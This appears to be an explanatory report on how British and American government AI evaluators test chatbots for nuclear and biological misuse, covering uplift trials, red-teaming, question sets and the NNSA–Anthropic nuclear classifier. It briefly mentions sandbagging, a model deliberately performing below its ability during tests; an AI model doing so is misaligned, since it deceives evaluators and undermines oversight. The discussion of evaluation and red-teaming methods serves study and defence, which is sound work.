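# Government AI evaluation bodies and their capacity to assess nuclear and biological misuse

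## What government AI evaluators do and what they must know

Government AI evaluation bodies are small technical offices that test advanced AI models for a state, often before the public can use them. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the tests assess whether a model makes a nuclear or biological attack materially easier, and for whom. Evaluators must consider both, because help that saves an experienced weapons scientist a few days changes little, while the same help might get a newcomer past the point where newcomers normally give up.

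Britain and the United States each founded an AI evaluation body in November 2023. Both depend on companies to hand over their models voluntarily, and neither can block a release.

### The British and American bodies

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, or the UK institute) began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and was then renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The prime minister announced a permanent "AI Safety Institute" on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter from the science secretary to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). It launched a week later at an international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025, when the institute was an established part of the science department, the government replaced "Safety" with "Security"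 in its name. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the institute's director linked the change to a more focused remit (Beaumont, 2025). By the end of 2025, the institute had tested more than 30 models.

The American body has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised that the US and UK institutes would work "in lockstep". In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which NIST (2025) said would stay within the agency. Lutnick had said of AI that May, "We're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Since autumn 2026 the US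 centre has been the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording comes from a White House executive order that directs agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Government evaluators' access to models depends on voluntary commitments. At Bletchley Park, a group of governments and the leading AI companies agreed on the importance of working together on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The American companies made a similar voluntary commitment to the Commerce Department under President Biden. These commitments did not give the testers a veto over releases. The UK institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023),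 states that the institute is not a regulator, takes no responsibility for release decisions and does not aim to declare any system "safe".

Events in September 2026 showed the weakness of a voluntary arrangement. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) cites press reports from that month that the White House had asked American companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, though the institute wrote in September that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In an interview reported in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has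 to be clear-eyed about how long any arrangement will last. Plans he set out in October did not change the legal position. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 went a little further. It set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and asked companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to anyone else outside the company (Federation of American Scientists, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and the process does not cover biology or nuclear weapons.

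An evaluator without a veto has to persuade. It can show a company where its trained refusals, conversation filters and other safeguards fail, or warn ministers that a threat has changed. Either audience may ask how good the evidence is.

### From a threat scenario to a judgement

A complete evaluation of weapons risk has six steps. The evaluators describe a threat scenario, list what the attacker must accomplish, choose a stand-in task that is safe to test, set up a comparison group, score the results, and use the scores to judge the real risk. Published evaluations often omit one or more of these steps. An invented example, based on a task some schools already use in biology lessons, shows what each step contributes.

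Evaluators define a scenario first because "could this model help a terrorist?" is too vague to test. They might choose one person with a science degree, little laboratory experience, a modest budget and a chatbot subscription. A different attacker would require a different test. A state programme, for example, employs people who already have the skills, so evidence about beginners would be of little use in judging what a model adds there.

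Next, the evaluators list the steps between that person and an attack. For a biological weapon, the main steps are planning, obtaining materials, production and release, which specialists divide into smaller tasks. The evaluators look especially for tasks at which the person would probably fail without help, because a model does not remove an obstacle by explaining something the attacker could have found in a textbook.

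The third step replaces the dangerous task with a harmless one that requires some of the same skills, because no responsible evaluator will ask volunteers to produce a pathogen. In the example, volunteers try to make a safe laboratory strain of bacteria glow green by giving it a jellyfish gene. The exercise teaches nothing about weapons, but it requires clean handling, attention to a written procedure and some ability to work out what went wrong if the bacteria don't glow.

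The fourth step is to add a comparison group, which lets evaluators measure the chatbot's effect. If 12 of 40 volunteers succeed with the chatbot's help, nobody can tell whether it mattered until another 40 have tried without it. Evaluators should assign volunteers to the two groups at random and give both groups the same bench, materials and hours. The comparison group usually gets internet search, since a real attacker would have that anyway. The difference between the groups' results is the model's *uplift*, which is how much better people do with the model than with other resources. Evaluators could also give the comparison group an older chatbot or an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) to measure what the new model adds to help that is already available.

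Scoring is easy here because the bacteria either glow or they do not. The evaluators can also record partial progress, such as whether the cells grew at all, and keep the people who do the scoring ignorant of which group each volunteer belonged to. Say that 12 of the 40 volunteers with the model succeed, or 30%, against 8 of the 40 without it, or 20%. That looks like a rise of half. But the standard error of the difference is

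√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.096,

or about 10 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −9 to +29 points. The same trial is compatible with a model that gets in the way and with one that more than doubles the success rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 30%, at the conventional 5% significance level, the evaluators would need about 290 volunteers in each group.

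Even a precise score leaves the last step, which is a judgement about the world outside the laboratory. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability is a product:

P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the chance of completing one step, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. If there are five steps and each has a probability of one half, the attack succeeds about 3% of the time. A model that raises a single step from 50% to 90% brings the total to 5.6%. A model that raises all five to 70%, a smaller gain at any one point, brings it to nearly 17%. The bacteria trial measures something like one of these five numbers, and measures it on a substitute. Real attackers may also persist for months where volunteers stop after a week, and they have to work in secret, without a safety officer down the corridor. People who know both the science and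 the attackers have to weigh these differences, and they may disagree.

One of the UK institute's first exercises shows that an evaluation can yield useful information even if it doesn't test a group of people working without AI. As the AI Safety Institute (2024) described it, specialists from the security company Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into separate tasks, compared a language model's performance on each with that of experts, and gave the model a score. The institute concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which the models of the day could make a novice more capable, and it could hardly have claimed more without an unaided group for comparison.

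### Four kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to gather comes from *question sets*. Evaluators put the same questions to many models and compare the scores. The UK institute's staff did this with 101 microbiology questions and found that accuracy rose from about 5% for models from 2021 to 60% for models from 2023. Such comparisons show the pace of change well, and evaluators can rerun these automated tests whenever a company changes its model. The institute called the tests "broad but shallow". A correct answer may repeat what any textbook contains, and it does not show whether a person could act on it.

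Low scores are also hard to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge, its safeguards may have made it refuse, or the testers may have written poor prompts. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology used the term "evaluation-capability gap" for this problem of evaluators underestimating what a system can do. A newer concern is *sandbagging*, in which a model performs below its ability during a test, and the UK institute has experimented with ways to detect it. A low score is therefore reassuring only when engineers have made a serious effort to get a high one. When they have, a model that still fails basic questions with its safeguards reduced is unlikely to guide anyone through an advanced project.

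In *red-teaming*, experts talk to the model at length and try to get harmful help from it, often starting from weak points that the question sets have revealed. A biologist can ask follow-up questions, notice subtly wrong answers, and recognise advice that is rarely published. A single convincing conversation can establish that a model is able to give dangerous help. Failing to find such help is much weaker evidence that the model cannot give it, because another expert with another week might have found some. Red-teaming also does not show what help a novice would get, since a novice may not know, as an expert does, which questions to ask or which answers to distrust.

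Evaluators have to assess separately what a model can do with its safeguards reduced or removed and how much effort it takes to get past them. A very capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous today than a weaker one without any, but safeguards can fail after release while the model's capability remains.

*Uplift studies* measure how much a model helps people. One group attempts a task with the model, another attempts the same task with ordinary resources, and the evaluators compare the results. Of the methods so far, only this one measures what the government needs to know, which is how much easier the model makes the task than other resources do, and for whom. The UK institute's early work found that in many cases web search and language models gave users broadly the same information, though the models were sometimes faster. In some uses the models could coach people and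 help them solve problems in a way that search could not. They were also often wrong, and the institute thought they might even leave a novice worse off. A test of the model alone would miss this effect, since it arises only when someone believes a bad answer and acts on it.

In most uplift studies, participants work only on paper or on a screen, for example by writing a plan that experts mark. In biology, much of the difficulty lies in carrying out the plan. *Wet-lab trials* are uplift studies in which participants work at a laboratory bench with real but harmless materials. Evaluators can use them to test whether a model's advice makes up for missing tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. These trials are slow and expensive, and groups are small because each trial needs a laboratory, supervisors and several weeks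 of the participants' time. By the time the results are ready, companies may have replaced the models tested. The results are also hard to generalise, because participants who succeed with safe bacteria might not be able to manage a dangerous organism, and those who fail after two weeks might succeed within a year.

An evaluator with a few weeks before a release will probably have to rely on question sets and red-teaming, and interpret the results using earlier trials with human participants. This assumes that models that score higher on the fast tests also tend to give real users more help. The assumption is reasonable, but a body that never runs the slower human trials has no way to check it.

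Autonomous agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools, complicate this scheme. The UK institute listed tests of agents among its methods as early as 2024. When an agent does the computer work, the user's skill matters less for that part of the task, though a person must still do any physical work. A trial that asks people to follow advice could therefore miss some of the help an agent provides.

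### The expertise behind each step

*Knowledge of real attackers* is relevant to the first and last steps. Someone has to identify which groups want such weapons, what resources they have and why earlier attempts failed. Intelligence services and police hold much of this information, and an evaluator without access to them may spend its effort on a purely hypothetical threat. The British arrangement includes the National Cyber Security Centre and the government's defence science agencies, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The US centre's remit includes coordinating with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

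Evaluators need *weapons-relevant science* to list the steps in a project and choose a stand-in task. A microbiologist can tell which steps stop people and whether making bacteria glow requires the same skills. Scientists also write the questions, conduct much of the red-teaming and mark answers. Their mistakes affect all later work. If they pick a stand-in that is too easy, even the most careful trial will measure the wrong thing. General scientific training is not enough, because someone who has spent a career sequencing genes may know little about how pathogens spread through the air, and training in biology or chemistry does not prepare anyone to judge a question about nuclear weapons.

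Evaluators need *AI engineering* to test a model fairly. Engineers connect the model to the tools that a determined user would have, give it enough time and computing power, and notice when a poor result comes from a fault in their own set-up. They also build software so that colleagues can repeat a test on the next model. The UK institute's package for this, Inspect, is free, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that evaluators in several countries, including the United States, use it.

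Evaluators need *experimental design and statistics* for both the comparison and the score. A statistician would have told the organisers of the invented bacteria trial, before they recruited anyone, that 80 volunteers were too few. Tests without human participants require the same skills, because models give different answers to the same question on different attempts and graders disagree about what counts as right. Beaumont's list of the institute's 2025 work includes a family of statistical models for estimating how reliable the graders are.

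*Secure handling of classified material* is needed at any step that involves secret knowledge. It requires cleared staff, protected rooms and computers, and rules about what may leave them. This is difficult to arrange because governments don't want to type classified questions into a company's servers, and companies don't want to give a government agency a copy of their most valuable model. The UK institute's founding paper proposed developing secure methods for prompting or adjusting models with sensitive data.

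Secrecy also limits what outsiders can check. The UK institute publishes only part of its results and keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the tests, for example by training a model on the questions. This is a sensible precaution, but it means the public has to take much of the work on trust, and outside scientists cannot find errors in tests they have never seen.

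These specialists need not all work in one office. In early 2024 the UK institute had about two dozen researchers and drew on 22 partner organisations. But someone inside the institute must know enough to ask partners the right questions, and to notice when the biologist's answer does not fit the engineer's set-up.

### How nuclear and biological risks differ

A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either takes industrial plants that are expensive and hard to hide, and states guard the existing stocks. Much of the detailed knowledge of weapon design is also secret, and the United States has unusually strict laws protecting it. Secrecy is probably a weaker barrier than the difficulty of getting the material. In the 1960s, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They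 produced a design that the laboratory took seriously, but they had no way to get the material to build it.

In the product above, the probability of obtaining material is close to zero for almost any private group. If it is one in a thousand, the whole attack has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, even if a model makes every other step certain. This is a reason to expect the nuclear uplift for individuals to be small. It applies less to states, which can build the plants and might finish the work sooner with technical advice. Help with smuggling or producing material would also matter more than help with design, so an evaluator who tested only design knowledge could miss the assistance that matters most.

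Biology has no single material as scarce or as easy to guard as fissile material. Scientists publish a great deal about disease-causing organisms because doctors and vaccine developers need it, and much of the equipment has ordinary uses. Access to some dangerous organisms is restricted, but the difficulty of acquiring practical skill protects the public more. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, it caused no known case of the disease. If a chatbot could patiently teach such a group the skills it lacked, a successful attack might become much more likely. A wet-lab trial is the most direct way to study whether a chatbot can do this.

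Assessing nuclear and biological misuse therefore requires different evaluators. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology argued in 2023 that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security" because these require very sensitive knowledge. That is nearly true for nuclear weapons, because a private company cannot lawfully assemble the secrets it would need to tell a correct answer from a plausible one. The argument is weaker for biology, where a company can hire microbiologists and pay for a laboratory trial with harmless materials. There, the government adds intelligence about attackers and independence from the company that wants to sell the model.

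The published priorities of the two bodies reflect this division. In 2024 the UK institute chose chemical and biological capabilities and cyber-attacks as its two areas of misuse work. The US centre leads only unclassified evaluations, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. Neither list includes nuclear weapons. The people who look after those weapons have the relevant expertise, and in the United States they work at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department.

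## The US nuclear agency's tests of Claude

In April 2024 NNSA began testing Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic. The agency's laboratories employ the people who design American warheads and study foreign ones, and its specialists began by red-teaming the model. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had used what they learned to build a classifier, a program that searches users' conversations for worrying nuclear content. Most public information about the programme comes from Anthropic.

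### Testing inside a top-secret system

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* made the programme public in November 2024. NNSA had started with Claude 3 Sonnet and was by then testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, in a pilot due to end in February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in a top-secret environment. It prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, which runs separate data centres for classified US government work.

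A classified cloud makes secret tests easier to arrange because the testers can type a classified question without sending it to the company's ordinary servers, and the company can make its model available without giving the agency a copy to keep. In a top-secret system, a weapons specialist can also discuss secret material with Claude, supply a correct detail to see whether the model builds on it, and compare the answer with what the laboratories know. On the public version, the specialist would have to stop as soon as the conversation approached anything secret. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic has described the questions, so it is unknown how far the testers used this freedom.

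Anthropic did not disclose the findings either. It told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. The public therefore cannot tell whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave any dangerous answers, which attackers NNSA had in mind, or whether anyone compared the model with a search engine. Even published findings from red-teaming would mainly show what an expert could get out of Claude. The decision to build a classifier suggests that NNSA saw conversations worth watching for, though a cautious agency might have wanted one even if every answer had been useless to an attacker.

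The programme had political support when it began. In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI models in classified settings. The next month, Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. This one did at first, but in February 2025, the month the pilot was due to end, the new administration dismissed some NNSA staff.

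### Why the testers need clearances

When Anthropic announced the classifier, it said nuclear information is so sensitive that a private company struggles to evaluate the risks alone. Much of the difficulty comes from the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which defines a category called *Restricted Data*. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has declassified or formally removed from the category.

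The US government holds that Restricted Data are secret from the moment they exist, even if the person who worked them out has never held a government job. Lawyers therefore call them "born secret". Most other American secrets become secret only when an official decides to classify them. A person generally needs a security clearance and a work-related reason to get lawful access to Restricted Data.

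In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no clearance and had drawn on public sources and interviews. A judge issued a preliminary injunction, but the government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, and no higher court ever ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine is constitutional. Similarly, a language model trained on a vast number of public documents might combine harmless pieces into something the government regards as secret, without anyone at the company noticing.

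If Claude confidently explains how some part of a weapon works, an Anthropic physicist without a clearance can use textbooks to check that the explanation breaks no law of physics, but she cannot tell whether real weapons work that way, because the results of decades of weapons tests are classified. A wrong answer may look as plausible to her as a correct one. Anthropic might therefore block ordinary undergraduate physics, or let through a sentence that a weapons designer would immediately recognise as the information a beginner was missing.

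Hiring a retired weapons designer only partly solves this problem, because the designer would still have a duty of secrecy and could not lawfully explain to uncleared colleagues why an answer was alarming. Even confirming a colleague's guess with a nod can reveal information. The Energy Department tells its cleared staff neither to confirm nor to deny classified information that appears in public, because confirmation would show readers which of many rumours to believe.

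Wendin Smith, then the NNSA official in charge of counterterrorism and counterproliferation, told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That is hard to dispute for weapon design, but less obviously true for smuggling, purchasing and concealment, where customs officers and intelligence analysts may know more.

The US centre could not take over the work with its own staff, because it leads only unclassified evaluations. An interagency task force set up in late 2024 connects the centre with the Energy Department, but the people who can judge a model's answers on nuclear topics still work at the department.

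### From a secret list to a working classifier

After about a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which help distinguish conversations about developing a weapon from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team. The company's policy and safeguards staff then turned it into a classifier that sorts conversations as they happen.

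Anthropic and NNSA tested the classifier on synthetic prompts because Anthropic would not share its users' conversations with a national security agency and NNSA would not share its secrets with Anthropic. Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more like them, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number of prompts at more than 300 and reported that a company spokesperson gave privacy as the reason for avoiding real conversations. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the cycle.

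In this test the classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries, labelled the other 5.2% as harmless, and raised no false alarms. Axios corrected an early version of *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* that had described the 5.2% as harmless conversations wrongly flagged. A missed query may help an attacker, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or interrupts a student.

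The three published figures also reveal something about the test set. Let *h* be the share of prompts that were concerning. Since every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate was 0.052*h*, and

1 − 0.052*h* = 0.962, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were about what the classifier was meant to detect, although Anthropic describes nuclear conversations on its service as rare. If the set contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Eighty harmless prompts without a false alarm are weak evidence about a system that must handle millions of harmless conversations, because the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7% by the usual 95% standard.

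Synthetic prompts also tend to be clear examples of their type, while real people ramble, joke, write fiction and change the subject. Someone with bad intentions may spread a project over several weeks of questions that each look innocent, which a set of separate prompts does not test. The test prompts also came from NNSA's own examples, so a good score shows that Anthropic's software accurately reflected the agency's concerns. It is little evidence of how the software would handle dangers that NNSA had not thought of, or that the agency considered too secret to put on the list.

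### What 96% accuracy means in use

A classifier's usefulness depends heavily on how rare dangerous conversations are. In a hypothetical set of 10 million conversations, 1 in 100,000 is concerning, and the classifier detects 95% of the concerning ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Anthropic's test found no false alarms, but a test of that size could easily have missed a 1% false-alarm rate.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
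|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Concerning | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,094 | 9,899,906 | 10,000,000 |

The share of flags that are correct, which statisticians call the *precision*, is

95 / (95 + 99,999) ≈ 0.00095,

or about one in 1,050. The classifier is nevertheless 99% accurate. A useless program that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate, because it would be wrong about only 100 conversations out of 10 million. With numbers like these, accuracy says almost nothing about how well a classifier works or how much labour it creates.

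At two minutes each, reading the 100,094 flagged conversations would take more than 3,300 hours, about a year's work for two people. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the company would need over 400 reviewers a day to find 95 cases. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. To show that a classifier was that accurate, testers would have to run about 300,000 harmless conversations through it without a false alarm.

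In addition to the synthetic test, Anthropic ran the classifier on a percentage of real Claude traffic. Events in the Middle East had people discussing nuclear weapons, and the classifier soon wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second step it calls *hierarchical summarization*, which reviews several flagged conversations together and so has more context than the classifier.

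A second step can make an impractical first one usable. Suppose, in the invented example, that the second step clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. About 1,000 false flags and 90 true ones would remain, which one person could read in a working week. But the two steps together would miss 10 of the 100 concerning conversations instead of 5. Anthropic's announcement gave no false-alarm rate for real traffic, before or after the second step, so outsiders cannot redo this calculation with real numbers.

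The company did report one encouraging result. During routine tests, some of its red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and the classifier caught them. This was a fairer test than the synthetic one, because the red-teamers were not trying to match a list. But they still asked openly alarming questions, which a patient attacker would avoid. The classifier's misses in real use are also nearly impossible to count. In the invented example, a reviewer would have to read about two million unflagged conversations to find one that the classifier should have caught.

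### Whether chatbots add to nuclear risk

Sceptics doubt that such tests will find much. The basic science of the bomb is 80 years old, and every nuclear-armed state built its first weapon without a chatbot. Amateurs have also got surprisingly far on paper, as young physicists at Livermore did in the 1960s. *How large language models can reconstruct forbidden knowledge* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who drew up a crude design in the 1970s from textbooks, declassified reports and enquiries to suppliers. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him no secret information, awarded him an A and took the paper out of circulation. Phillips had no fissile material, so he could not build a bomb.

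Another complaint is that outsiders cannot check the programme. Anthropic gains from appearing powerful enough to need the attention of weapons experts and responsible enough to invite it, and secrecy protects that impression whether or not it is deserved. The government is also a customer. In July 2025, a month before the classifier appeared, Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* announced that about 10,000 people at one of NNSA's weapons laboratories would have access to Claude, for research that includes nuclear deterrence. This doesn't show that anyone softened a test, but an outside body with no such contracts would be easier to trust.

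Anthropic and NNSA had set out their case for the tests in November 2024. Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy work, said that industry built the models while the federal government had the "unique expertise" to evaluate certain national security risks. Smith spoke of a "national security imperative" to test whether AI could produce outputs that pose nuclear or radiological risks. Both argued that qualified people should test for these risks, whatever the results turned out to be. Neither claimed that Claude could help anyone build a bomb.

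The sceptics' history shows that states can build nuclear weapons without chatbots, but a chatbot might still save them years, and some states have tried and failed. Libya bought centrifuge components and even weapon design documents from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its programme in 2003. Lack of money was not its main problem. It had trouble making complicated equipment work, and constant technical advice might conceivably have helped with that.

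*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), in the journal *Risk Analysis*, argues that language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a state needs to design a bomb and conceal the work. According to the paper, control has until now depended on the difficulty of getting fissile material and the visibility of large nuclear plants. In the paper's simulation, technologies that help proliferators improve at a different pace from those that help detect them, which increases uncertainty about who is building what. The simulation rests on assumptions about progress and does not measure how much a language model would help a proliferator. The paper notes that there is relatively little systematic academic research on the question.

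On the evidence available, the sceptics are probably right about individuals and small groups, but it is unclear whether they are right about states. The classifier is unlikely to detect a state's secret weapons programme, because a government has little reason to discuss one with an American company's chatbot when it can run an open-weight model privately on its own computers. In that case, the tests may be more useful than the classifier. If NNSA knows which parts of a weapons programme current models can speed up, it can tell intelligence agencies to expect shorter warning times.

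NNSA could provide better evidence on the dispute by running an uplift study. It could model the study on the old Livermore exercise, recruiting capable engineers with no weapons experience and having cleared specialists mark their work. The government would learn more from setting them problems in running an enrichment plant than from testing them on weapon design, since Libya already had design documents. The marks would have to stay secret, but NNSA could probably publish the size of the groups and the kind of help tested, which would let outsiders judge how seriously to take the conclusion.

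### What followed the classifier

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy the arrangement. It promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool, but none of the announcements or early reports named a company that had done so. Adoption matters because someone refused by one chatbot can try another.

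There is less public information about nuclear risk for newer Claude models. Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long document on a model's tests and safeguards, with each major release. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks together. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 listed chemical and biological evaluations in its contents but had no separate nuclear section. The change in headings is weak evidence about what was tested. Anthropic may have decided that biology matters more, or it may have moved the nuclear material elsewhere, and classified tests could have continued without appearing in the card. The list of contents doesn't show whether government specialists have examined the newest models for nuclear risk.

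Relations between Anthropic and the government had meanwhile broken down because the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of Claude and Anthropic refused to drop its bans on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February 2026 President Trump told most agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. On 4 March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations. Anthropic described the designation as punishment in a contract dispute, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

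After the order reached the nuclear agency, an NNSA spokesperson said that the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The statement did not mention the red-teaming or the classifier, and it left open whether the tests had stopped. A ban on using a company's technology need not prevent the government from testing it for danger, but testers in a classified cloud have to run the model, so a cautious official might read the order as covering them.

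Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. The White House chief of staff personally approved the continued supply of Claude to the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. In June an anonymous official described a joint exercise in which Anthropic's Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems within hours, though it may not have been able to exploit them in that time, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). That month the administration ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, and the company responded by switching them off for all customers. By 1 July the Commerce Department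 had agreed to lift the restrictions, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

These exceptions show that the obstacle to testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2026 was mainly political. The intelligence agencies wanted Anthropic's help with their computers badly enough for someone senior to arrange it. Nuclear-risk tests bring no such immediate benefit to the agency that runs them, and they may have had no equally powerful sponsor. NNSA could also test another company's models. According to Salem, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said hours after Trump's order that OpenAI would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network, so using a model in a top-secret setting is no longer as novel as it was in 2024.

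Anthropic can keep running its classifier without NNSA, using the indicators it received by 2025, but updating those indicators would be harder. If a new model gives a kind of answer that they do not cover, Anthropic's staff may be unable to tell that it is dangerous. The people who could tell them work for a department that the president has ordered to stop using Claude.

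## The UK institute's biology and chemistry tests

NNSA's findings about Claude remain secret, but the UK institute (AISI) has published a summary of its biology and chemistry results. For its first two years, AISI shared these results mainly with other parts of government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. In December 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends across its tests, drawing on work with more than 30 models.

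The institute found that the best models outscored people with doctorates on written questions, gave better advice about failed experiments, and helped non-experts write laboratory instructions. It published much less evidence on whether beginners can then do the laboratory work.

### The questions and the experts

The institute has used question sets since its early days. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported how five language models answered more than 600 private questions written by experts. The questions ranged from textbook biology to advanced chemistry and automating laboratory work. Human experts had web search and up to an hour to answer the same questions, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Three of the five models did about as well as the experts, and one did slightly worse. The fifth gave many answers that were incomplete or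 only partly correct.

By 2025 the institute was using two private sets of more than 280 questions each, one for biology and one for chemistry. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that multiple-choice questions are easy to mark automatically. The institute chose open-ended questions, which a model cannot answer by picking from a list, and uses other language models to mark at least some of the answers.

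The experts in the 2025 comparison had doctorates or what AISI considered equivalent experience, such as four years or more in biosecurity policy. A policy specialist may not know why a cell culture has died, so the label "PhD-level" covers a wide range of practical skill. The experts averaged 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry on questions the institute had deliberately made difficult. The institute did not report how many experts took part or how much their scores varied.

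Comparing a chatbot with experts shows whether it could serve as the knowledgeable colleague that an amateur attacker would probably lack. The comparison does not measure uplift, because no amateurs take part.

### Knowledge and troubleshooting

AISI expressed most of its scores relative to the experts. In biology, the models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, and by 2025 the best model scored about 60% above them. In absolute terms, scores rose from about 23% of the marks to about 61%. A model released in early 2024 was the first to beat the biology experts, and another beat the chemistry experts later that year.

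Chance does not explain the 23-point gap. If each of 280 answers is either right or wrong, a score of 61% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The institute also ran each task 10 times per model and put error bars on its charts. The experts' 38% is less certain, because a few unusually weak or strong people could have changed it.

The institute also asked models to work out what had gone wrong in an experiment. Troubleshooting matters more for misuse than general knowledge does, because beginners often fail at this point and textbooks rarely cover their particular mistake. The experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. The first model to beat them appeared in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could beat them. The best scored almost 90% higher than the experts, or about 83% against 44% in biology.

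Beginners may not be able to describe what they are looking at, so the institute wrote some questions around photographs, for example of bacterial colonies in a dish. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three such tasks. Models did much worse than the experts until the second quarter of 2025, when one model beat them on two of the tasks. In all these tests, the question writers had already noticed the problem and chosen the right photograph, which someone working alone would have to do before carrying out the advice.

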